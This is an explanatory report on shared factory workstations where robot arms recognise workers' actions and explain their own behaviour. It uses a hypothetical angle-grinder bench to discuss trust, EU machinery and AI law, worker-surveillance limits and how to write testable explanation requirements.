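# Explaining Automation and Recognising Human Actions on Shared Factory Floors

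## Shared factory floors and the two requirements

Industrial robots are programmable machines, mostly jointed arms, that weld, lift, fasten and carry things in factories. In a traditional plant, they work in a cell behind a fence and stop if somebody walks in. Some manufacturers have removed the fence so that a person and a robot can work within reach of each other. A robot in this setting often has two requirements to meet. It should recognise what the worker is doing, and it should explain to the worker what it is doing and why.

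Only a small share of industrial robots are built to work beside people. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Press Releases* (2026) that 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are meant to work near people without a permanent fence. By the federation's count, they made up 10.5% of the 541,302 robots installed in 2023, or about 57,000 machines. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. Neither figure measures how many people share a task with a robot, because companies also use cobots for jobs that involve no direct interaction.

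### How people and robots share space

A robot and a worker can share a factory floor in roughly four ways. A fence can separate them. They can work side by side without a fence, each in their own area. They can share one area but take turns in it, so that the arm sets down a part and retreats before the worker steps in. Or they can work on the same part at the same time.

Plain descriptions are safer here than the established names, because sources define the names differently. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Human-robot collaboration*, an overview from a German research institute, "cooperation" means taking turns in a shared space. In an infographic from the International Federation of Robotics, it means acting simultaneously on a shared task. EU-OSHA uses it for separate tasks that serve a shared goal, such as when a robot prepares parts for an assembler. Fraunhofer and the federation use "coexistence"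 for work in separate areas without a fence, while EU-OSHA uses it for work in a shared area without a shared task.

Most cobots in use today work beside people or in sequence with them. The International Federation of Robotics (2020) also describes a more demanding level, responsive collaboration, in which the robot adjusts to the worker's movements in real time, for example by turning its gripper to match the angle at which the worker presents a part. The federation warned that such a robot's movements are not completely predictable, and it expected few industrial examples soon. That forecast is six years old, but there is still a trade-off between responsiveness and predictability. When an arm follows the worker's movements more closely, the worker is less able to memorise what it will do, so explanations become more useful.

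### The angle-grinder workstation

A worker might assemble an angle grinder at a bench while a robot arm fetches parts and holds the housing. An angle grinder is a hand-held power tool with a spinning disc and a guard that covers part of the disc. The robot arm is hypothetical, but the assembly job comes from *IMPACT*, in which Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026) filmed 13 people taking apart and reassembling commercial angle grinders in a laboratory, over 112 trials. The job involves 12 components and 4 types of tool.

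Workers can do the job in any order that respects a graph of prerequisites, which sets out which steps must come before others. A robot arm programmed for one fixed sequence would bring the wrong part to a worker who had chosen a different valid sequence. Workers also make mistakes and correct them. Wen and colleagues labelled about 14% of the recorded segments as anomalies, such as a wrong part, a wrong tool or a step out of order, and another 2% as recovery from an anomaly. Nine of the 13 participants were novices, so an experienced workforce might well make fewer mistakes, though it would still make some.

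The workstation also mixes the forms of sharing. The arm and the worker move around the same area while the arm fetches, and work on the same part while it holds the housing. Rules that keep them apart cannot work during the holding phase, but EU-OSHA describes two protective methods that suit it. Under a monitored standstill, the arm stays powered, but the control system ensures it stays still while the worker fits something. Under power and force limiting, the arm may move and even touch the worker, but only within set limits on force and pressure.

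### Human-centred automation and Industry 5.0

Human-centred automation is designed around the abilities, needs and authority of the people who work with it. The concern behind it predates cobots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers leave operators the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate, while the operators' skills fade from lack of use. Billings (1991) defined human-centred automation for the cockpit in a NASA report, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, after accidents in which automation had worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe at the time.

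Several of Billings's principles apply almost directly to the grinder bench. Automated systems must be predictable, the system and its human operator must be able to monitor each other, and each must know what the other intends. The principles don't transfer perfectly from aviation, though. Billings could start from the fact that American regulations give the pilot in command nearly unlimited authority. An assembler on a production line has no such authority, so somebody has to decide how far the worker may overrule the arm.

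Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's programme for industry that serves workers, sustainability and resilience as well as output. The Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021) presented it as a complement to Industry 4.0 rather than its successor. Industry 4.0 began as a German initiative in 2011 and came to stand for digitally connected production. On the factory floor, the central idea of Industry 5.0 is that technology should adapt to the worker, not the other way round. The paper also calls for every worker to be able to get an algorithmic decision explained. It is a policy paper and is not legally binding; the legal duties come from other sources. The programme is still running, and the Commission lists among its results a prototype tool, shown in March 2026, that organisations can use to assess themselves against the three aims.

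In *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) surveyed a core set of 39 papers and found no publicly documented and validated system that uses live estimates of a worker's condition in scheduling or task allocation and also takes feedback from the worker.

### What "recognising the worker" can mean

Presence detection means sensing that a person is there, and where. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar measure the distance between worker and robot. As EU-OSHA describes it, the system calculates the minimum distance from the speeds of both, the response times of the brakes and controls, and the accuracy of the sensors. If the person comes closer than that, the arm stops. The calculation doesn't depend on what the worker is doing, so presence detection is a good basis for a safety function but a poor source of explanations. A safety function is a machine function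 whose failure can raise the risk of injury, and it must therefore meet proven reliability levels.

Action recognition means labelling what a person is doing, from video or other sensor data. In the grinder recordings, each hand gets its own label, which pairs a verb with a noun, and there are 137 valid pairs per hand. Separate labels make sense because the left hand may be steadying the housing while the right drives a screw. Aganian, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *ATTACH Dataset*, annotated 51.6 hours of assembly work this way, with a cobot assistant in mind, and more than 68% of their labels overlap in time with another. A system that allows only one label at a time would misdescribe much of such work.

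Even a correct action label does not show the assembly state, meaning which parts of the product are fitted, missing or wrongly fitted. For example, the label "tightening the guard" can be correct even when the guard is on the grinder the wrong way round.

Action anticipation is predicting what a person will do next. Wen and colleagues define a short-range and a long-range version of this task. In the short-range version, a model has to name a hand's next action before it begins. In the long-range version, it sees two steps of the assembly and has to forecast the next five. Since the steps can be done in several valid orders, some long-range errors are not caused by the camera or the model, because the worker may not have decided what to do next.

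Estimating fatigue or mental load differs from recognising actions because it concerns the worker's condition, not the activity. A worker who slows down while tightening a screw may be tired or may have felt the thread catch, and the label "tightening" fits both cases. Pereira and colleagues consider physical fatigue estimation the better developed of the two. One deployment they describe put sensors on 43 workers in a real plant and predicted fatigue continuously, but models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. For mental load, they cite a 2025 review that found no reliable method for assessing it across different work environments. Wen and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, for each trial instead of inferring mental load from the video. Such monitoring also raises legal questions.

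### Explanation, status and legible movement

A status display, such as an amber lamp or the word "waiting", shows the machine's state. An explanation gives the reason for that state, or for a past or future action. The kind useful to a worker is usually an operational explanation, which gives the reason in terms of the work and makes clear what to do next.

Engineers often use "explanation" in a different sense. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes explainable AI as research on conveying the rationale behind a model, or an approximation to it. At the grinder bench, that might be a heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the label "tightening". This could help someone debugging the camera system, but probably not a worker with a screwdriver in one hand. An approximate rationale can also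 be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually caused the behaviour.

Movement can inform a worker too, without any message. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call a motion legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. They call it predictable if it matches what the observer would expect, given the goal. In their model the observer weighs each possible goal G against the part of the path seen so far:

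P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

A legible path raises the probability of the true goal early in the movement. Suppose the guard and the disc lie side by side on a tray. Anyone would expect a straight reach for the guard, but for most of its length that reach could just as well end at the disc. A reach that curves away from the disc reveals the target sooner but looks slightly odd. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) had already reported experiments in which legibility and predictability conflicted.

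Legible movement shows a robot arm's goal but not the reason for it. When the arm stops, the worker has no new movement to interpret, and the stop is often what the worker needs explained.

### Trust, reliance and adaptability

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the usual definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine do the job. A worker may trust the arm completely and still fetch the disc by hand because calling the arm takes longer, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace watching what people do.

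Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both can cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. EU-OSHA's list of cobot risks includes anxiety and distraction when workers trust the cobot too little, and reduced vigilance when they trust it too much.

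Trust can also be specific to a function, and at the grinder bench it should be. If the arm always grips the housing securely but the camera system often mislabels actions, a sensible worker trusts the grip and double-checks the labels. The corresponding behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help people do this.

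To overrule a machine, workers need some ability to carry on without it. Human adaptability is workers' ability to adjust to changed tasks, faults and machine behaviour, and to take over when needed. In *Towards a cognitive assistant supporting human operators*, Angulo, Chacón and Ponsa (2023) argue that automated systems cannot deal with unanticipated situations, while workers learn from experience and so make up for flaws in the design. Their claim about automated systems is probably too strong as a general rule now, but at this bench, where the arm fetches and holds, the worker still has to deal with a stripped thread.

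### Why the explanation depends on the recognition

The arm has picked up the disc and stopped short of the bench. A screen beside it shows "I am waiting because you are still tightening the guard." The message makes two claims, and either can be false while the other is true. The first is that the worker is still tightening the guard, and the second is that the arm is waiting for this reason.

Suppose the worker has finished with the guard and is wiping the housing, but the camera system still outputs "tightening". The arm is waiting because of that label, so the message gives the real reason for the wait but is wrong about what the worker is doing. Now suppose the worker is tightening the guard, but the arm stopped because a scanner detected a hand inside the safe distance. The message describes the worker correctly but gives the wrong reason for the stop. A worker who believes it will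 finish the screw, leave the hand where it is, and wait for an arm that does not move. Better recognition would fix only the error about the worker. To fix the wrong reason, the designer has to build the message from whatever actually stopped the arm.

It follows that no message can safely be more specific than what the system has detected:

| Message on the screen | What the system must have established | How the message can turn out false |
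|---|---|---|
| "Stopped: someone is too close" | Presence | The scanner registers a trolley |
| "Waiting: you are still tightening the guard" | Current action | The worker has finished and is wiping the housing |
| "Waiting: the guard is on the wrong way round" | Assembly state | A hand hides the guard and the system guesses |
| "Fetching the disc: you need it next" | Next action | The worker has chosen another valid order |
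| "Slowing down: you seem tired" | Fatigue | The worker is taking care over a difficult screw |

Explanations can also help correct recognition, because they can expose errors that a status lamp would hide. A worker wiping the housing cannot tell from an amber light why the arm has stopped, but can see from the message that the label is out of date and correct it if the designer has provided a button. This works because people know what their own hands are doing. It works much less well for a message about the guard's position if the worker cannot see the guard from that side of the bench, and the worker may then believe a wrong reason that is stated confidently. A worker who has to correct the screen every few minutes will also stop reading it. When the camera system classifies an action with low confidence, the designer can have the screen show only that the arm is waiting, which is less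 helpful but true.

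## What the law requires of the machine and of worker monitoring

In the European Union, product law binds whoever builds the grinder bench and covers how the arm moves, stops and communicates. Rules on AI, data protection and employment mostly bind the employer and limit what a camera may record about the person working at the bench. These rules take effect at different times.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
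|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Employer | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act ban on inferring emotions at work | Supplier and employer | 2 February 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for systems that manage or evaluate workers | Supplier and employer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

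### The duty to explain

The most direct duty to explain comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and, according to the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists the health and safety requirements for machinery. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account at least seven principles.

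The last of these, point (g), is new and concerns machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such machinery to respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or movement. It must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

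This provision is weaker than a free-standing right to an explanation. Explaining is one of several ways to reduce strain on the operator, and the words about what and why appear in brackets as an example. They also concern planned actions, so they fit a message like "I will fetch the disc when you finish the guard" better than one about why the arm stopped a moment ago.

The duty falls on the manufacturer, who may not be the company that made the robot. A bare arm that cannot yet do a specific job usually counts as partly completed machinery, and the firm that combines the arm, gripper, camera and software becomes the manufacturer of the finished station. A factory that builds a station for its own use has the same obligations, according to the recitals (the opening paragraphs that give a law's reasons) of the European Union's regulation. So does a factory that modifies an older cobot in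 a way the original manufacturer did not plan, if the change raises the risk enough to require significant new protective measures. Stations lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay there under the old rules, so many cobots will work for years without being subject to point (g).

The phrase "where relevant" narrows the duty, and so does a general principle at the head of Annex III, under which a requirement applies only if the corresponding hazard exists in foreseeable use or in foreseeable abnormal situations. An arm behind a fence is unlikely to startle anyone, but an arm that carries a disc towards somebody's hands may well startle them. Another general principle makes the requirements mandatory, but if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to achieve an objective fully, the manufacturer must get as close as possible. Since any cobot supplier can put a sentence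 on a screen, this principle hardly excuses a machine that gives no explanation, though it might excuse one that sometimes gives the wrong reason.

The bigger uncertainty is what "self-evolving" means. The term is not among the regulation's 38 definitions. On a narrow reading, an action-recognition model is not self-evolving if the supplier trains it before delivery and it never changes afterwards. The recitals support that reading where they describe machines that can learn to perform new actions, and the risk assessment rules refer to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life.

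On a broad reading, any behaviour that a machine acquires through machine learning counts as self-evolving. One recital justifies stricter treatment of self-evolving safety systems on the grounds that they depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen model has at least the first two traits. Another recital exempts software from independent assessment if it cannot learn or evolve and is programmed only to execute certain automated functions. A frozen neural network arguably meets the first condition but not the second. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the term and argues that it covers far more than many technologists would assume. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but a cautious manufacturer would still treat the frozen model as covered, because adding a message costs little compared with redesigning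 a station later.

The Commission is preparing an official guide that could help, although it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' web page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the guide's progress, listed four published chapters as of 11 November 2026, on cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None covers ergonomics. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-supported safety functions.

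Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that give a product a legal presumption of conformity. They may instead choose another solution and justify it in the technical file. In August 2026 there were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. Until they appear, manufacturers have to assess risks against the current state of the art, as the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026) advise.

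For point (g), a credible technical file would identify the hazard, such as the worker not expecting the arm to arrive with the disc. It would describe the message or movement that signals the arm's approach, and include evidence that operators wearing ear protection at that bench notice and understand it in time. An amber lamp or a legible reach would probably not be enough alone, since neither shows the operator both what the arm will do and why. A message also cannot make up for missing protection, because Annex III puts safe design first, protective measures second, and informing users about the remaining risks last.

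### Work pace, stress and limits on the arm

Several other requirements apply whether or not the machine is self-evolving. Section 1.1.6(d) requires manufacturers to take into account the principle of avoiding a work rate that the machine determines. If the arm holds out the disc as soon as the camera system registers the last turn on the guard, the worker has a loaded arm waiting at every step, and the machine sets the pace even though nobody programmed a cycle time. The worker sets the pace if the arm instead keeps the disc ready nearby and brings it on request, though each handover may take longer. Manufacturers must also take into account the principle in point (e), which is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This counts against a design in which the worker must keep reading a screen to know whether the arm is about to move.

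Section 1.3.7, on moving parts, requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact, and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways that suit how people and machines share the space. It covers both coexistence without direct collaboration and direct interaction, and the grinder bench involves both. An arm is likely to cause stress if the worker can't foresee its next movement, so the manufacturer has a reason to make clear what the arm will do next even if a frozen model falls outside point (g). The section sets no threshold for stress, so the manufacturer has to choose a measure and defend it.

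Section 1.2.1, on control systems, sets stricter rules for self-evolving machines, which must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. At the bench, an arm that has learned a worker's habits could change the order in which it fetches parts, but it could not reach into an area the manufacturer never assessed. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

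The same section requires self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems to record data on safety-related decisions. The data must be kept available for one year, exclusively to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A separate rule for control systems in general requires a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions uploaded after sale.

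The contents of the one-year record depend on the design. If a conventional laser scanner alone triggers the arm's safety stops, and the action label is used only to decide when to fetch a part, the record need not include what the worker was doing. If the label is also used to help decide whether the arm may safely approach, the record could include a year of data about the worker's actions. The model would then also need a conformity assessment by an independent body if it counts as self-evolving. Keeping action recognition out of the safety function is therefore better for privacy and makes certification simpler.

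### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans some practices and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include certain safety components in regulated products. Those duties cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. They were due to apply directly to machinery until *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later.

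The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from one section of an AI Act annex to another. As a result, most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

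The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplicate work. EUROGIP gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. Its manufacturer could have faced one conformity assessment under the AI Act for the component and another under the Machinery Regulation for the complete machine. The burden matters because about 98% of companies in this sector are small or medium-sized, according to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation. A single set of requirements could also suit machines better, since its writers can start from stopping distances and the hazards of crushing and cutting rather than from AI in general.

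Trade unions opposed the change. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the AI Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplication. A recital in the Omnibus itself supports this. It describes the Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, and lists three provisions that let companies include AI risks in their existing procedures. The overlap was therefore more manageable than supporters of the change suggest, although companies would still have had to learn and apply two laws.

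Ståhl and Romani also warn of a legal gap until 2028, but their case here is weaker because the high-risk duties for AI in machinery had not yet started. The law firm Cooley gives the duties' original start date as 2 August 2027, and the Omnibus also postponed the equivalent duties for other regulated products to August 2028. Workers did lose certainty about what the duties will contain, because a promise of equivalent rules replaced an existing text. The Machinery Regulation's own provisions on self-evolving systems will apply in the meantime, but they contain no detailed rules on training data or bias.

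Whether the new rules will be weaker depends on what the Commission writes. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and reflect the Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Article 26, which requires employers to tell workers about a high-risk system, is not on that list, so the Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry that duty over for AI safety components in machinery.

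The change was also controversial among specialists and legislators. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the machinery amendment was presented at short notice and had long been contentious. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Parliament had wanted to move all the listed product laws in the same way, but the final text moved only machinery.

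Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani accept that this offers some continuity, but point out that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. Cooley reports that the AI Act's standards were themselves late, and that this was the main reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as employment.

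Much of the grinder bench may fall outside the high-risk category anyway. Under the Omnibus, an AI component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that serve only user assistance, convenience, automation or performance don't qualify. A screen that explains the arm's next move is user assistance, and a label that triggers the arm to fetch the disc is automation.

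A component can still count as a safety component if its failure endangers people, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. If the camera system wrongly labels the guard as finished and the scanner still stops the arm in time, the mistake causes only a delay. Without an independent scanner, the same mistake could injure someone. Ståhl and Romani fear that legislators will narrow the definition further and exclude systems such as AI-supported braking on forklifts.

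### When recognition becomes surveillance

A camera system that labels what each hand is doing can also record a worker's day minute by minute. An employer could use that record in decisions about pay, discipline or dismissal, and the worker may never see it. Describing the camera as a way to help the robot adapt better to workers does little to address this concern, because the same data serve both purposes.

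The Omnibus leaves the AI Act's rules on worker management in place. They apply to AI systems intended to allocate tasks on the basis of a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. These rules probably don't cover an arm that waits for the end of "tightening", but they do cover a system that gives the harder grinder models to workers it has classed as fast, because it both evaluates workers and allocates tasks on that basis. Systems covered by these rules are high-risk, and the duties for them start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. The Act exempts some lower-risk tools, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile individuals.

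Before employers use a high-risk system at work, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision that significantly affects them, such as a refused promotion. Because the right covers only decisions about the person, it would not help a worker who wants to know why the arm is waiting.

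The ban on inferring emotions at work is already in force, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Authorities began enforcing the Act's prohibitions on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act's recitals distinguish emotions, such as anger or satisfaction, from physical states, such as pain or fatigue. A message that reads "you seem tired" therefore falls outside the ban, while a system that infers frustration from a worker's face falls within it unless an exception applies. Mental stress is harder to classify, so a designer who doesn't need to estimate it would do better to leave it out.

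The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring a person's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which includes behavioural characteristics. Read literally, this definition could cover action anticipation, such as a model that predicts from hand movements that the worker is about to reach for the disc. That reading is probably too broad, because the recital gives only emotions as examples. The ban mentions only emotions, but emotion recognition outside the ban is still a high-risk use. A supplier of anticipation software should therefore document why its product falls outside the definition.

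Data protection law applies whatever a system's risk category under the AI Act, and the Omnibus leaves the GDPR's rules largely unchanged. Action labels are personal data if anyone can link them to a worker, which a shift rota usually makes possible. Consent is a weak legal basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer, so companies tend to rely on a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against workers' interests. They must tell workers what they collect and why, collect no more than the purpose requires, and delete it when that purpose ends. Systematic camera monitoring of employees usually requires a formal impact assessment before it starts. Fatigue estimates may count as health data, which is subject to stricter rules.

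Under the GDPR, an employer that collects action labels to coordinate the arm can't simply start using them for performance reviews. It also normally can't leave a dismissal, or another decision of similar weight, entirely to an automated system.

In some countries, workers can influence the design before anyone installs the camera. In Germany, Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer at a site with a works council therefore needs the council's agreement before switching on the action-recognition camera, and a conciliation committee decides if they can't agree. In many other EU countries, worker representatives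 have rights to information and consultation but no comparable veto.

### From recognising actions to rating people

An experiment at a cobot station shows how easily workflow data turn into ratings of people. In *Automatic generation of insights from workers' actions in industrial workflows*, de Arriba-Pérez, García-Méndez and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell expert workers from inexpert ones. Over one week, three experts and two inexpert workers fed small parts into a quality-control station, where a camera inspected the parts and a cobot removed the faulty ones. The researchers didn't film the workers, but took their data from the station's sensors and from a tablet assistant that guided the workers.

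The two best models classified 29 of 30 work sessions correctly (97%). Experts performed 20 of the sessions, so labelling every session "expert" would have scored 67%. For individual parts, the best model was right 79% of the time, and it attributed 20 of the experts' 165 parts to inexpert workers. An occasional wrong label would matter if it affected a worker's pay, though it might not in a training tool.

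Even the 97% is weak evidence of how well the method would rate workers it had not seen. The researchers did not keep each worker's sessions together when they split the data, so a model could train on some of a person's sessions and be tested on the others. With only five people, it may have learned individual habits rather than expertise. The experts kept a small buffer of parts next to the station so that they could feed the next one in quickly, and this one habit separated the two groups almost perfectly.

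This habit was a useful discovery because the instructions on the tablet did not mention it and a trainer could teach it to newcomers. But the system also generated reports about numbered individuals. One lists where "worker 7" under-performed and over-performed in a particular task, and others compare workers with their own previous week and with their colleagues. Both plant managers and workers can receive these reports. The researchers present the explanations as a way to make the model more transparent, but here a manager could be reading about a worker rather than a worker reading about the machine. Such a system would very likely fall under the AI Act's rules on evaluating workers if it were used in a real plant.

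Finding the buffer trick probably didn't require individual ratings. Session length correlated strongly with expertise in these data, so an analyst could have compared the quickest sessions with the slowest, without names or worker numbers, and looked for differences in how people handled the parts. With only five workers, colleagues could still guess who did a session, so the analyst would need to pool data from many more people before sharing the results.

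### Limiting what the system collects

The designer of the grinder bench can make misuse harder by limiting what the system collects and keeps. The system can convert each video frame into a skeleton, a set of coordinates for the worker's joints, and discard the image. This removes faces, clothing and most of the background. The data can still identify workers, because the rota shows who was at the bench and people can have recognisable ways of moving. A skeleton can't show whether the guard is on the wrong way round, so checking this requires a view of the part. A second camera can provide that view if the designer aims it at the housing and crops out everything above the wrists.

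Processing the video on a computer at the bench is another safeguard. The arm needs only the current label, such as "tightening", so the images don't have to reach a company server or an outside supplier. This protects workers only if the local computer doesn't store the video or send a full history of labels elsewhere. A works council could ask for a technical check of the outgoing network traffic, since a promise in a contract is harder to verify.

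How long the system keeps data should depend on why it collects the data. To decide when to fetch the disc, it may need only the last few seconds of movement, which it can overwrite continuously. But deleting everything could harm workers, because an injured worker may need data that was erased under a strict privacy policy. Ståhl and Romani describe an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to detect a pedestrian, and part of their complaint is that no record exists to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

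A reasonable compromise is a short event log. When the arm makes a protective stop or a worker reports a fault, the system saves the scanner reading, action label, arm command and software version from a few seconds before and after the event, but not the worker's name. The employer and worker representatives can agree in advance who may open the log and when it expires. They need this agreement because the one-year safety record in the Machinery Regulation is only for national authorities, and the regulation's wording doesn't give worker representatives access to it.

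The simplest way to protect workers from ratings is not to compute them, and the bench can do its job without worker numbers, speed rankings or expertise labels. If the arm adapts to individual preferences, such as being handed parts from the left, the worker can select a profile at the start of a shift and delete it at any time. A manager can check whether the station works well by looking at totals for the whole line, such as how often workers correct the screen. The employer should also put these limits in writing, because a later software update could add individual scores without visibly changing the bench.

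### How the United States differs

The United States has no federal counterpart to point (g). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general machine-safety rules, employers' broad duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and voluntary industry standards. The country also has no comprehensive federal privacy law for private-sector employees, so protection depends heavily on the state. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects certain biometric identifiers, including scans of hand or face geometry, and workers can sue over violations. It is debatable whether joint coordinates from a bench camera count as such a scan. California's general privacy law covers employees' data. Unions can bargain over monitoring, but most American factory workers don't have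 one.

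## Writing requirements that can be tested

Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine may have to communicate its planned actions in a way operators can understand, but the regulation sets no threshold for understanding, so whoever builds the grinder bench has to set one. A testable requirement specifies a situation, something to measure and a limit. For example, when the arm stops short of the bench with the disc, the screen must show the reason within half a second. "The robot should be explainable and understand people" can't be tested, because two people could watch the same shift and disagree about whether the robot met it.

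Choosing a requirement's situation and limit is harder than writing the sentence. One way to choose them is to observe the work, list the moments when the worker and the arm depend on each other, identify what information each needs then, and estimate the consequences of each error.

### Observing the work

EXPLAIN, a European research project with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, gathered needs in this way from 2022 to 2025. It covered eight use cases in process industries and related fields, including pulp and paper, mining, power generation and electronics. ITEA, the programme behind the project, says in its leaflet *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* that the researchers observed and interviewed experts at their workplaces before building anything. They then tested and revised prototypes through interviews, surveys and real-world trials.

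The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, collects the partners' advice. Its interview protocol starts with the process, its risks and the operators' goals, and later covers whether existing systems are always correct or hard to understand. This order makes sense because few operators have worked with mature AI, so they can describe their work much better than they can describe the explanations they would want.

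The guidebook recommends two ways to analyse what the researchers find. Task analysis links goals and information needs to each stage of the work. At a pulp mill, for instance, a change to the digester, which cooks wood chips, can take hours to have a visible effect, so operators need help forecasting the results at that stage. Work domain analysis starts from what the system has to achieve, not from the tasks users describe. At the grinder bench, task analysis would show that the worker reaches for the disc after the last guard screw. Work domain analysis would start from the guard's purpose, protecting the future user, so the designer would ask whether the guard is on correctly even if no worker had raised the question.

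The project then rewrote each need as a question a user might ask, such as "Has this happened before?" or "How certain is the prediction?" A question is easier to test than a need for "transparency", because a tester can check whether the user got an answer.

The methods transfer to the grinder bench better than the findings do. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (2023), a paper from the same project, gives the example of pulp mill operators who can accept or reject recommended actions. Power plant operators in the guidebook wanted the AI only to alert them, not to act. An assembler has less time than these operators and no free hand, and the robot arm is already moving. The project also had trouble recruiting experienced operators, whose workload left little time for trials.

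The designer needs to know what the screen must explain before choosing which actions the camera system should recognise. The guidebook's suggestion to consider explainability once the AI performs well is therefore wrong for this purpose, though it may suit the choice of an explanation technique.

Another method takes less effort and works before a prototype exists. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of a German electricity grid operator tables that set out, step by step, what a user does and how the software responds. The employees noted where they would want an explanation. In sessions of 40 to 50 minutes, they identified 153 needs, or about 12 each. Of these, 105 concerned a specialised program that the company had only recently introduced and 48 concerned Microsoft Teams, even though the Teams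 tables had more steps. Workers should therefore be able to identify many needs for an unfamiliar workstation.

For comparison, Burgath and colleagues cite *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025). Its 34-minute interviews produced about 12 needs per person, and its 54-minute focus groups about five. Interviews were quicker but required an interviewer. These counts are weak evidence of quality, since the participants had been told to look for needs and nobody has checked whether the same needs arise in use. Only one of the 153 needs concerned the user interface, because the tables barely describe it. The tables are a good source for a long list of needs, which observation at the bench can then shorten.

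### Finding the moments of dependence

Coactive Design, a method that Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, helps with the next step. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) summarises its three requirements for people and robots that depend on each other: observability (access to relevant information), predictability (a sound expectation of what the other will do) and directability (a way to influence the other). Each requirement applies to both the people and the robots.

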